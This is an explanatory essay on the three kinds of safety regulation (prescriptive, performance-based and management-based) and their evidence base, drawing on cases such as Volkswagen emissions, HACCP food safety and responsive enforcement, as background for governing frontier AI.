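# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation, and their use in frontier AI governance

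## What are the three kinds of safety rule, and when does each work?

Safety regulation consists of binding rules through which governments try to reduce the harm that firms do to workers, customers and the public. Without such rules, firms tend to do too little to prevent harm, because they pay for prevention while other people bear much of the damage. Governments can choose among three kinds of rule. Prescriptive regulation tells a firm what to do. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan. Scholars developed these categories by studying factories, railways and food plants. Writers on AI governance now use them to sort proposals for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities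 of the most advanced existing ones.

Suppose a government wants to keep a frontier model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A prescriptive rule might require the developer to install a specified type of filter that refuses any request about a listed pathogen. A performance-based rule might let the developer choose the safeguards but require that fewer than one in a thousand attempts by expert testers produce usable instructions. A management-based rule would leave both the safeguards and the target to the developer, but require it to investigate how its model could contribute to such an attack, write a plan to address the risk, carry it out, and revise it as the model changes. A developer could obey any of these rules and still release a dangerous model, because the list may omit a pathogen, the testers may not think of the right question, or the plan may be poor.

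### The stage at which a rule intervenes

The typology took this form in two 2003 articles co-written by Cary Coglianese, a scholar of law and political science then at Harvard. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) reports on a 2002 workshop of agency officials and specialists in Washington. It contrasts performance standards, which fix an outcome, with design standards, which fix the means of reaching it. Most writing on regulation treated these two as the options. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) added the management-based kind, which regulators in several fields had already begun to use, apparently independently of one another.

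Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they apply: planning, acting or output. Output includes by-products such as pollution and injuries as well as the goods the firm sells. All regulation ultimately aims to change outputs, but it can do so by intervening at any of the three stages. Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, apply at the acting stage and specify equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply at the output stage. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They list what a plan must cover, such as hazard identification, measures against those hazards, monitoring and staff training, but let the firm decide the details. The US Department of Agriculture imposed a management-based rule on meat and poultry processors in 1996.

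Some rules that look like separate kinds also fit into this sorting by stage. A tax on emissions belongs with performance-based regulation, since the regulator still has to measure each firm's emissions. Disclosure rules are harder to place. If a law makes firms gather and publish information so that their managers will notice problems and act on them, Coglianese and Lazer count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation. If the law's purpose is only to inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal, and the regulator must then decide whether to prescribe the label or only the result.

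### Loose rules, tight rules and mixtures

Performance standards can be loose or precise, as two versions of a railway rule from the workshop show. The first requires railways to control plants beside the track so that vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility." The second requires that it "remains at least three feet away." Both are performance standards because the railway can choose whether to mow, spray or pave. An inspector can check the second with a tape measure but has to use judgement to apply the first, so the railway cannot be sure in advance what the inspector will accept. Some firms dislike that uncertainty enough to prefer detailed instructions, especially small firms, which may lack the staff to work out their own method. But the precise version requires someone to know that three feet is the right distance, and Coglianese and colleagues point out that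 regulators sometimes have a poor grasp of how such a threshold relates to the harm they care about.

A very narrow performance standard can be hard to tell from a prescription. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites a 1988 court opinion that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark hardly differs from a rule requiring cars to have lights. Standards with broad goals can also become prescriptive. A regulator may set only an overall level of safety for a nuclear plant, but then insist on one approved method of calculating it, which brings back most of the rigidity that the performance standard was supposed to remove. For this reason, the workshop participants preferred to speak of a spectrum of how much discretion the firm has. How specific a requirement is and what it targets are separate questions, and AI governance scholars discuss specificity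 under the heading of principle-based and rule-based regulation.

Regulators also mix the kinds. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger cars to be designed so that parts of the car absorb the force of a crash, and it sets how much they must absorb in tests. Other rules prescribe a technology but contain an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method performs as well. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a 2018 paper, found that pure versions of either approach are rare. Management-based rules also tend to come with narrower rules about particular hazards, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

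In 2018 a National Academies committee proposed new labels for types of rule, partly because some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a requirement to run a risk management programme. Its *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one cause of a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Prescriptive rules become micro-means, performance-based rules micro-ends and management-based rules macro-means. The fourth category, macro-ends, covers legal liability for accidents and general duties such as keeping a workplace free from recognised hazards. The committee doubted that liability alone would be enough to prevent catastrophes, since firms may underestimate the danger and bankruptcy limits how much they would pay.

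### Two tests for choosing

Coglianese and Lazer start from what it costs a government to research, write, monitor and enforce a rule. They argue that if all of this were free, the form of the rule would not matter. An agency could write an infinitely detailed technology rule and update it with every invention, charge each firm exactly what its pollution costs society, or judge every firm's plan without error. Real agencies have to limit what they spend on information. Firms can usually learn more cheaply than government how to reduce the harm they cause, but they have little reason to spend the money or to tell the regulator what they know. The regulator has to find a way to use firms' knowledge despite these weak incentives.

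Which kind of rule works best depends on two conditions. The first is whether government can measure the output cheaply, either directly or through a reliable proxy. For example, an agency can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney. The second is whether the regulated firms are alike, which requires both that most firms have similar operations at a given moment and that their technology stays fairly stable over time. An industry of near-identical firms that all change their methods every year would not meet this condition. Because each condition can be met or not, there are four possible combinations.

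| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Output costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

In the top left cell, the regulator can identify a method that suits nearly everyone and check the result, so either kind of rule can work. Coglianese and Lazer generally expect the performance standard to cost less, because a firm that must use a given device has no incentive to look for a better one. In the bottom left cell, the regulator cannot check the result but knows what works, so a prescriptive rule can work because an inspector can confirm that the firm has installed the required technology. The workshop participants reached a similar view through different reasoning, suggesting that design standards might be better where the risk is high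 and proven technology exists.

Where firms differ but outputs are easy to measure (the top right cell), requiring a single method would be wasteful for some firms and useless for others. A limit on the result lets each firm choose its own method. A uniform limit still costs some firms far more to meet than others, which is the usual argument for tradable permits.

In the bottom right cell of the table, government can neither measure the result nor name a method that suits every firm, so the argument for management-based regulation there is partly one of elimination. For it to work, government must understand in general terms what it wants and be able to say what a good plan contains. It must also get firms to take the public goal seriously when they plan, and to follow through afterwards. If it cannot, Coglianese and Lazer expect that firms will not implement costly plans in ways that serve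 the public. They add that mandated management might sometimes beat the available technology even in a uniform industry, so the table narrows the regulator's options but does not settle the choice.

### When the measurement misleads

Everything in the top row depends on measuring outputs, and some outputs are hard to measure. A monitor on a smokestack can read emissions continuously, but a regulator cannot wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a nuclear plant's meltdown rate. For rare catastrophes, the regulator has to accept a prediction instead, usually from a computer model.

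The workshop participants knew of several weaknesses in such models. So many factors contribute to a rare event that no simulation can cover every combination. The modeller has to assume how people will respond to a fire alarm and make a value judgement about what temperature in a burning building is acceptable. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm, without necessarily lying, presents or interprets its models so that its approach looks safe, though a disinterested examiner would find problems. As models grow more complex, fewer outsiders can check them, so the agency either hires experts or accepts the firm's analysis too readily.

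Others at the workshop were more hopeful. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of each way a system could fail, at least deals systematically with uncertainty that exists whether or not anyone models it. The complaint can also be made against prescriptive rules, which can serve as a "fig leaf" over a level of safety that nobody has ever calculated. That criticism seems right, but it doesn't make a firm's own prediction easier to verify. A more practical suggestion was to watch for early signs of trouble, such as frequent reactor shutdowns. These don't by themselves mean a reactor is dangerous, but they may indicate problems at the plant, and a regulator can count them.

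Performance standards, such as limits on car exhaust emissions, can be evaded even when regulators have instruments to measure the outcome. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full controls on only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health, at up to 40 times the legal standard on the road, and those with 3.0-litre engines at up to nine times.

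Outsiders discovered the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel vehicles over set routes with portable measuring equipment. Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2014) reported the results that May. One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

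Exhaust falls in the favourable row of the table by the two tests above, and the laboratory instruments worked. But they measured how a car behaved during a test, which the regulator had taken as a proxy for how it behaved on the road. Coglianese drew the general lesson in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that a performance-based rule can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes.

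Coglianese grants the objection that Volkswagen committed fraud, that the law already banned such "defeat devices", and that a dishonest firm can cheat under any kind of rule. The objection fits an earlier case less well, because there it was disputed whether manufacturers had broken the rule or only built to the test. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over a dozen or so combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but on the open road they shifted into a mode that favoured power and fuel economy. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers denied that they had installed defeat devices and eventually settled with the EPA for $83 million.

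Firms can also meet a standard without cheating and still defeat its purpose. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also had trouble opening them, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Coglianese gives both examples in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, and calls the fault tunnel vision, in which the regulator writes one goal into the standard and the firm meets it at the expense of another.

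### What the comparisons have found

Successive US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards where they can, but in 2003 Coglianese and colleagues could not find any systematic study of whether these work better than the alternatives. They had searched the academic literature and asked workshop participants, other colleagues and an international mailing list on regulation. Several participants thought performance standards were probably preferable in the vast majority of situations, but they and others recognised that there was little evidence for this. More than a decade later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still judged the case for them largely theoretical.

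New Zealand adopted performance-based building rules in the early 1990s, and a crisis of leaking, mouldy buildings followed, affecting nearly 90,000 by the highest estimates. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the failure, reports that the country switched in 2004 to a more conservative regime that was still performance-based. This is one country with no comparison group, so it cannot show how a prescriptive code would have done over the same years.

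American petrol rules come closer to an experiment. Petrol gives off volatile organic compounds, vapours that help to form ozone, and some are far more reactive than others. Federal rules limited the total and let refiners decide how to meet it. California also capped the most reactive compounds individually. Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air?*, compared ozone readings before and after each rule took effect, in places with and without it, and found that the flexible federal standards did not improve air quality. Refiners had removed the compounds that were cheapest to take out, chiefly butane, and these do relatively little to form ozone. California's rule cut ozone by 16 per cent in the Los Angeles and San Diego area. It also cost more, at 8 to 11 cents a gallon against 1 to 1.5 cents for the federal standards, according to the two economists' article in Resources, *Improving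 Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*.

A later analysis with new data weakens the contrast. In *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, a working paper still marked preliminary, Aldy and Auffhammer (2023) estimate that up to 2003 federal reformulated petrol reduced ozone by about 3 to 5 per cent and California's by 10 to 15 per cent. After 2003 they find no effect from the federal fuel and a reduction of more than 20 per cent in California, though some of that may be due to the state's other vehicle rules.

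But California's standard was stricter overall as well as less flexible, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of rule. The federal rule was also flawed because it counted every vapour alike. A performance standard that weighted each compound by its tendency to form ozone might have done much better while leaving refiners just as free to choose their methods.

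## How does management-based regulation work, and what has it achieved?

Food regulators turned to management-based rules because their older methods missed bacteria. Inspectors in American meat plants judged carcasses by sight and smell, a routine nicknamed "poke and sniff". Laboratory tests can detect the bacteria, but they cover only a few samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Agencies also could not prescribe one method for every firm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most foods other than meat and poultry, observed that no two juice processors use the same supplies, technique or building. Food safety therefore belongs in the cell of the table where output is hard to measure and firms differ.

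### From hazard to record

Regulators adopted a scheme called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). It grew out of work by NASA, the US Army and the Pillsbury food company in the 1960s, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute. American regulators issued HACCP rules for seafood in 1995, for meat and poultry in 1996 and for juice in 2001.

A firm that cooks ready-to-eat shrimp, for example, first draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could go wrong at each stage. Bacteria might survive the cooking or multiply afterwards in a store that is too warm. The firm then picks its critical control points, which are the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. These might be cooking and cold storage. For each point, it sets a critical limit, such as a minimum cooking time and temperature, and decides how and how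 often staff will check it.

The plan must also cover failures. If a batch misses the limit, staff have to find and remove the cause, bring the cooker back under control and keep any unsafe shrimp off the market. The firm keeps records of all this and uses them to check from time to time that the plan is working.

The rules give examples of hazards and responses but let the firm choose its own limits and equipment. An inspector therefore has to judge whether the plan is sound as well as whether staff follow it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also set performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in meat. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's powers, because it partly measured bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant.

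The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 demands much less. Facilities that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their use, plan every two years how to reduce it, and pay a fee that funds training and technical help, according to *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, a summary by the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan. But the firm need not carry out the plan, and the plan stays confidential, so neighbours cannot use it to put pressure on the firm.

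The law is based on the assumption that some firms are wasting money on chemicals without having looked for an alternative. The manufacturer Acushnet once spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil from metal rings. It switched to a water-based cleaner that cost less and worked as well. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction*, the firm's environmental director says the law pushed the company to go further than it already had.

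### What the law has to make compulsory

Coglianese and Lazer built a two-stage model to work out when requiring firms to plan is enough. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost Cp. Once it has a plan, it learns the payoff M (possibly negative) from carrying it out and decides whether to go ahead. Before planning, it knows only the expected payoff, E(M). The regulator can impose an expected penalty P1 for not planning and an expected penalty P2 for planning but not carrying out the plan. Each expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it.

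A firm will plan if the cost of planning, minus the net benefit it expects from carrying out the plan, is less than the penalty for not planning. It will then carry out the plan if the net cost of doing so is less than the penalty for not doing so. If both penalties are zero, four situations are possible.

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require |
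|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes: E(M) exceeds Cp | Yes: M is positive | Nothing |
| **B** | No: E(M) is below Cp | Yes: M is positive | Planning |
| **C** | Yes: E(M) exceeds Cp | No: M is negative | Implementation |
| **D** | No: E(M) is below Cp | No: M is negative | Both |

Voluntary environmental management schemes assume scenario A, and the Massachusetts law assumes B. Coglianese and Lazer think D is probably the most common. They put food safety in this category because investigators can seldom trace an illness to a particular plant, so plants have too little to gain from preventing illness. HACCP therefore makes both stages compulsory.

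In scenario C, a rule that holds firms to the plans they make voluntarily, but does not require them to plan, can discourage them from planning at all. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, and a 90 per cent chance that it will find nothing profitable. Without this rule, the firm can ignore any plan that would lose money, so E(M) is 10 per cent of $1 million, or $100,000. If planning costs $50,000 (an assumed figure), the firm plans and expects to gain $50,000.

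Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, or minus $100,000. The firm is then better off not looking for improvements, and the public also loses any benefit from the $1 million improvement.

To get the firm to plan again, P1 must exceed $150,000, which is the $50,000 cost of planning plus the $100,000 expected loss. If an inspector has only a 10 per cent chance of catching a firm that has not planned, the fine must be more than $1.5 million. The firm must also prefer spending the $2 million to paying the penalty for inaction, so P2 must exceed $2 million, which requires a fine of more than $20 million at the same chance of detection. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, the fines would need to exceed only $300,000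 and $4 million.

A firm can escape both penalties by paying for a cheap plan that finds nothing expensive to fix. This arithmetic misses that possibility because it treats planning as something a firm either does or doesn't do. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to hide costly findings when they know they will have to act on them. The regulator then needs to see the data behind the plan and have staff who can tell whether the plan fits the data. Scenario B is easier to police because the firm has its own reason to act on anything profitable it finds, so the regulator may only need to check that the firm made a serious effort to look.

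### How to write the duty and check the plan

A regulator has to decide how detailed the planning duty should be. Massachusetts asks for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using less of a chemical. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents is much more specific, listing eight matters that a firm's operating procedures must address, from initial start-up to equipment inspections, and requiring refresher training at least every three years. Loose wording causes inspectors the same trouble here as in a performance standard, and an inspector who has grown too close to a firm can interpret it in the firm's favour. But detailed wording removes the flexibility that makes management-based rules attractive.

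The FDA combined general binding rules with detailed guidance, which firms may depart from if they can show that their own method is as safe. Such guidance can lead firms to overlook a hazard it leaves out. *Federal Oversight of Seafood*, a 2001 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, noted that the FDA's guide did not list methylmercury, a poison found in shark and swordfish, as a likely hazard. A firm could therefore write a complete plan that ignored it. The FDA replied that most commercial species contain very little methylmercury.

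Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, while the United States does not. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to the FDA having far fewer resources for the task. Prior approval, which is also a feature of enforced self-regulation, helps most when nobody can define a good plan beforehand. It discourages firms from treating planning as mere paperwork, but the agency still has to inspect afterwards.

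How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a firm has installed a refrigeration unit, because the unit stays in place between visits. If staff clean work surfaces only when an inspector is watching, the agency may need someone on site almost continuously.

Some regulators let private auditors do part of the checking. Auditors who specialise in one kind of plant may work more efficiently than a government inspector, and they save the agency money. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. The regulator must judge whether the firm complied and, if not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

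Insurers have a stronger interest in finding problems because they pay the claims. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) describes a proposal by Howard Kunreuther and two colleagues to make insurance compulsory and have insurers inspect the firms they cover. The three suggested pilot studies and saw the idea as an addition to government inspection.

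### Compliance on paper

The seafood rule took effect in December 1997. In 1999 FDA inspectors looked at 2,470 products that needed a HACCP plan and found no plan for 22 per cent of them. More than half of the existing plans had serious deficiencies. GAO also reported that only 44 per cent of firms had a plan with all the required components, up from 31 per cent the year before. Among plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood, 40 per cent lacked adequate limits on time and temperature, which the shrimp plant above needs most. The FDA answered that its grading was strict, since a plan had to get all five basic components right.

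Inspectors often could not watch the plans in use, because in about 48 per cent of inspections in three FDA districts the plant was not processing the chosen product that day. The inspector read the paperwork instead and generally did not return. The FDA also lacked a full list of the firms it regulated, and searched for them in the yellow pages, among other places. When it found serious violations, it took an average of 73 days to approve a warning letter, against a target of 15 working days. Both expected penalties in the model were therefore probably low.

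A later evaluation, *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005), supports that reading. It covered 14,255 inspections at 4,443 American seafood plants. The share of inspections that found a HACCP violation fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2001, but the study found little evidence of a trend after allowing for differences between plants. Plants that were more likely to face an inspection complied better with the older sanitation standards, but the effect on HACCP compliance was not statistically significant.

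The FDA also waited about 10 per cent longer to reinspect plants with a HACCP violation, and 16 per cent longer to reinspect plants that lacked a required plan. Alberini and colleagues caution that the data cover the scheme's first four years, when firms and inspectors were still learning.

Meat plants always had USDA inspectors on site, yet GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) found that the department was not ensuring that plants' food safety plans met its rules. The inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but most lacked the training in microbiology to judge the plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review every plan. With a backlog that long, a plant must either keep an outdated plan or use a new one that the government has not reviewed.

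The department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were fewer than 1 per cent of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, an incomplete hazard analysis is a serious fault, because the scheme relies on firms to identify their own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only the firm has the expertise to see are often the easiest for it to leave out.

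### Effects on illness and pollution

Contamination fell despite the poor paperwork. After HACCP began, USDA tests found *Salmonella* about 10 to 60 per cent less often, depending on the meat or poultry product. The combined rate of seven bacterial food-borne illnesses dropped by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Neither comparison has a control group, and the USDA introduced its *Salmonella* standard in the same rule that required HACCP plans, so the improvements cannot be attributed entirely to the plans.

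The evidence on juice is stronger. The FDA proposed a HACCP rule for juice in 1998, two years after an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, according to USDA economists Buzby and Crutchfield. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses illness data from 1998 to 2008. Like Auffhammer and Kellogg's petrol study, it compares changes in an affected group with those in an unaffected one. Minor and Parrett estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and conclude that its benefits compare favourably with its cost.

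The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* disputes the need for the rule, arguing that only apple and orange juice were causing problems and that "the solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." If one treatment works for nearly every producer, a prescriptive rule would have been simpler. Minor and Parrett's estimate covers the rule as a whole, so it does not show how much the planning contributed. The FDA had predicted recurring costs of $23 million a year, or between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness prevented. The benefits justify that cost only if each case is very costly or if many more cases went unrecorded.

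The FDA extended similar duties to many other food facilities in 2015, again without a firm estimate of the benefit. According to The Regulatory Review's *Stopping Contaminated Food Hazards Before They Arise* (2015), the agency did not quantify the rule's total health benefits. It calculated only that the rule would have to prevent about 157,000 illnesses a year, or 17 per cent of those linked to the foods it covers, to justify its cost.

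The best evidence on pollution comes from the 14 American states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under such laws with those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash's summary of an earlier presentation of this research, the extra reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants.

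The main weakness is that plants report their own releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on similar state programmes, closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. The paper still finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

In Massachusetts, about 80 per cent of facilities in a 1997 survey said they had carried out some of the projects in their plans, though the law did not require them to. That fits scenario B, but the figure includes any facility that carried out even one small project. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed the planners who certify the plans and concluded in *Low Hanging Fruit* that planning had brought only limited change. In a later survey, reported in TURI's *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark*,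 the benefits facilities named most often were greater management attention, better worker safety and financial savings. The state reported that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999, but many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

The record on chemical accidents is harder to interpret. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the federal rule on managing hazardous processes dates from 1992, so some of the fall may have come before the rule.

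Coglianese and Nash weighed Bennear's results alongside three other studies of efforts to change how firms manage their environmental impact. In one, suppliers whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in other areas. In another, on a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had come before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies can help, but the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them "the mainstay of society's approach to environmental protection."

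Many participants at the conference behind their paper thought that the biggest environmental gains require heavy capital spending or a change of business strategy, and doubted that a planning duty alone would persuade firms to make either. Several believed that management-based strategies work only, or work best, when firms face a credible threat of stricter regulation. The metal finishers seem to have joined the voluntary programme partly because they hoped to prevent the tougher water pollution rules that the EPA had proposed for their industry in 1995.

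## What do responsive regulation and enforced self-regulation add?

The three kinds of rule differ in what they require of a firm, but an agency must also decide what to do when a firm ignores them. The seafood and meat inspections show how much depends on that decision. The best-known theory of how to respond is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. At the time, most regulators preferred to persuade firms, while most scholars of regulation wanted to punish them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency should persuade first and punish only the firms that do not cooperate.

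### Why start with persuasion?

Part of their argument comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a game between an agency and a firm. In his example, the agency wants to reduce sulphur pollution. It can enforce flexibly, overlooking technical breaches, or insist on the letter of the rule. The firm can make an honest effort or evade the rule where possible.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
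|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes an honest effort** | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

The firm and the agency face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. But if both act on that reasoning, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

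An agency can discourage evasion when it deals with the same firm repeatedly. Scholz recommends tit for tat, in which the agency is flexible until the firm evades, strict in the next round, and flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades once saves $1 million in that round but pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next, while it regains the agency's trust. Ignoring interest, evasion loses money on these figures if the firm thinks another round is more likely than not. A firm that expects never to meet the regulator again doesn't have this reason to comply, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with such a firm if it cares only about profit.

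Braithwaite had reached the same strategy by interviewing executives and watching inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers quite often did expensive things because the law required them, even where nobody would have prosecuted. Treating such people as cheats insults them and can turn them against the regulator. It also cuts off information, since staff tell a friendly inspector things they would hide from a hostile one. Persuasion also takes fewer resources than prosecution, and an inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

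Some firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Chester Bowles concluded from his work on American price controls in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These numbers are one official's impression, but they help explain why Ayres and Braithwaite want punishment available even though they expect most firms to cooperate.

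### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's responses as a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. In their example, the inspector begins by trying to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. It then moves to civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then temporarily shutting the plant or suspending the firm's licence. At the top, it revokes the licence permanently. When the firm starts to comply, the agency eases off. The steps vary by industry, and this set might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

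An agency needs the middle steps because it can seldom use a drastic power. If a broadcasting regulator's only penalty is to take a television station off the air, the station can safely ignore it on minor matters. Small penalties alone are also ineffective. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the US workplace safety agency for constantly imposing petty fines, which annoyed firms without giving them anything serious to fear.

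Escalation also discourages delay. If an agency is always willing to negotiate, a firm may gain by holding out for a better deal, even when compliance would cost little. In Coglianese and Lazer's planning model, the expected penalty has to exceed what the firm would save by doing nothing. A pyramid raises that penalty for firms that resist, without threatening the others.

Few firms should face the most severe sanction, but its existence affects how firms respond to a regulator's polite request. A firm that cares only about money can foresee that refusing will lead to harsher sanctions. Some owners would rather lose their business than obey, and only closure stops them. For these reasons, Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction, the less often an agency will have to punish at all.

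The book offers little evidence for this prediction. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". But the study could not measure whether they achieved their goals better than other agencies. A regulator may also leave a power unused because it is timid or too close to the industry.

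### The industry as a whole, and outside groups

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and consists of forms of regulation instead of penalties. The government begins by letting firms regulate themselves. If they abuse this freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to rules it writes itself and enforces at its discretion, and finally to such rules with automatic punishment. Each step gives the government more control but makes regulation less flexible. The threat of a further step gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose conduct might bring stricter rules on everyone. The metal finishers who joined the EPA's voluntary programme seem to have responded to such a threat.

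The repeated dealings that make tit for tat work also make it easier for a firm to capture its regulator, meaning to win it over to the firm's interests. Agencies often guard against this by rotating inspectors, but rotation breaks up the relationships on which cooperation depends. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring in a public interest group. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative could accompany the safety inspector and take the firm to court if the inspector did nothing.

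A firm can capture such a group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its place. They also think the group needs money and technical advice, because legal rights are of little use to people who can't afford to exercise them. They present this as a theoretical case and call for experiments.

### A company's own rules as law

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed the scheme that later became the second step of the industry pyramid. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. A regulator invites comments from outside groups and then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. It may not approve rules below the minimum the legislature has set.

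The company must also set up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough, and make some visits themselves. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the company's own approved rules is also an offence.

Parts of enforced self-regulation already existed. American coal mine operators wrote roof-support plans and submitted them for approval. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in prison for not following one of these plans, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. A federal court also upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from its own government-approved specifications, even though the cars still met federal emission limits. Departing from the specifications was an offence whether or not it caused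 harm.

Many of the strengths Braithwaite lists come from fitting rules to one company. Such rules can be simpler and more precise, can change faster because they set no precedent for other companies, and leave room for new methods of control. Large companies' internal rules already cover more hazards than government rules, and Braithwaite expects staff to respect rules their own firm wrote. The firm would follow one rulebook instead of two and pay for most of the enforcement.

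He also expects companies to catch more offenders. At one Australian drug plant, the American parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice.

The first weakness he discusses is the cost of approving so many sets of rules. Mine safety officials told him that most plans took them only a couple of working days to approve, though an innovative one could take 30. About 90 per cent of the dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and companies filled in. This kept the cost of approval down, but it also suggests that companies often have little interest in writing their own rules.

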